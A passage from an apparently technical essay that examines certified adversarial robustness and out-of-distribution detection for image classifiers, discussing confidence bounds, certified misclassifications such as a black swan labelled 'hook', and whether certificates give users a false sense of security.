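| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| SVHN | 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 3.5 | 0 | 23.3 | 25.9 |

Outlier exposure worked well on unmodified noise, so tests without an attacker would not have revealed its failure here. The paper describes CCU as having no loss in accuracy, but CCU's error on CIFAR-100 is 2.6 percentage points higher than the standard network's. The certified balls also surround pure noise, which is the easiest kind of foreign input to recognise.

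*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gives guaranteed upper bounds on confidence around images from other datasets. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.3 for MNIST classifiers, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues note that its bound is the same as one of their own. If class i leads each class j by at most M_ij in the ball, then

p_i ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−M_ij))

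To cap a network's confidence, a verifier applies the confidence bound from recorded margins in the opposite direction. Any class could become the confident one, so the verifier has to bound the logit lead of every class over every other, which takes 90 differences for ten classes. Proving that none of these leads exceeds 0.81 is enough to guarantee a confidence of at most 20 percent.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines guarantees for out-of-distribution inputs with high test accuracy. By design, its method does not cover manipulated images of classes the network knows. In one of Ghiasi and colleagues' examples, an altered photograph of a black swan receives a certificate for "hook". Swans and hooks are both ImageNet classes, so a guarantee for out-of-distribution inputs would not cover that error.

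### Did local robustness promise any of this?

Defenders of certification can reply that local robustness was not meant to exclude these errors. Its definition covers one ball around one input and sets no condition on correctness, other inputs or foreign objects. The attackers largely agree, as Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. both state that their attacks leave the certificates technically correct.

The reply defends the theorem well, but it is less convincing as a defence of how researchers describe it. Both of those papers describe a certificate as a guarantee that an input is not an adversarial example within the chosen distance. This is true if the attacker starts from a correctly classified image and changes it by no more than the certified radius, because the original then lies inside the certified ball around the altered image, and both must have the same correct label.

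A deployed system usually can't check whether the network classified the original image correctly or whether the change to that image stayed within the certified limit. It receives one image, without the original or a record of changes. If the images come from a fixed camera and the only disturbance is sensor noise of known size, the limit may be realistic, though the network could still have misclassified the undisturbed image. Someone who uploads an image to a website can change it by any amount. *Et Tu Certifications* warns that calling certified models robust to adversarial examples can give users a false sense of security. That warning applies to a system that trusts uploads more when their certified radius is larger.

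Even a stronger property, global robustness for confident inputs, would not exclude confident errors. It covers the whole input space, but a constant classifier with 100 percent confidence satisfies it.
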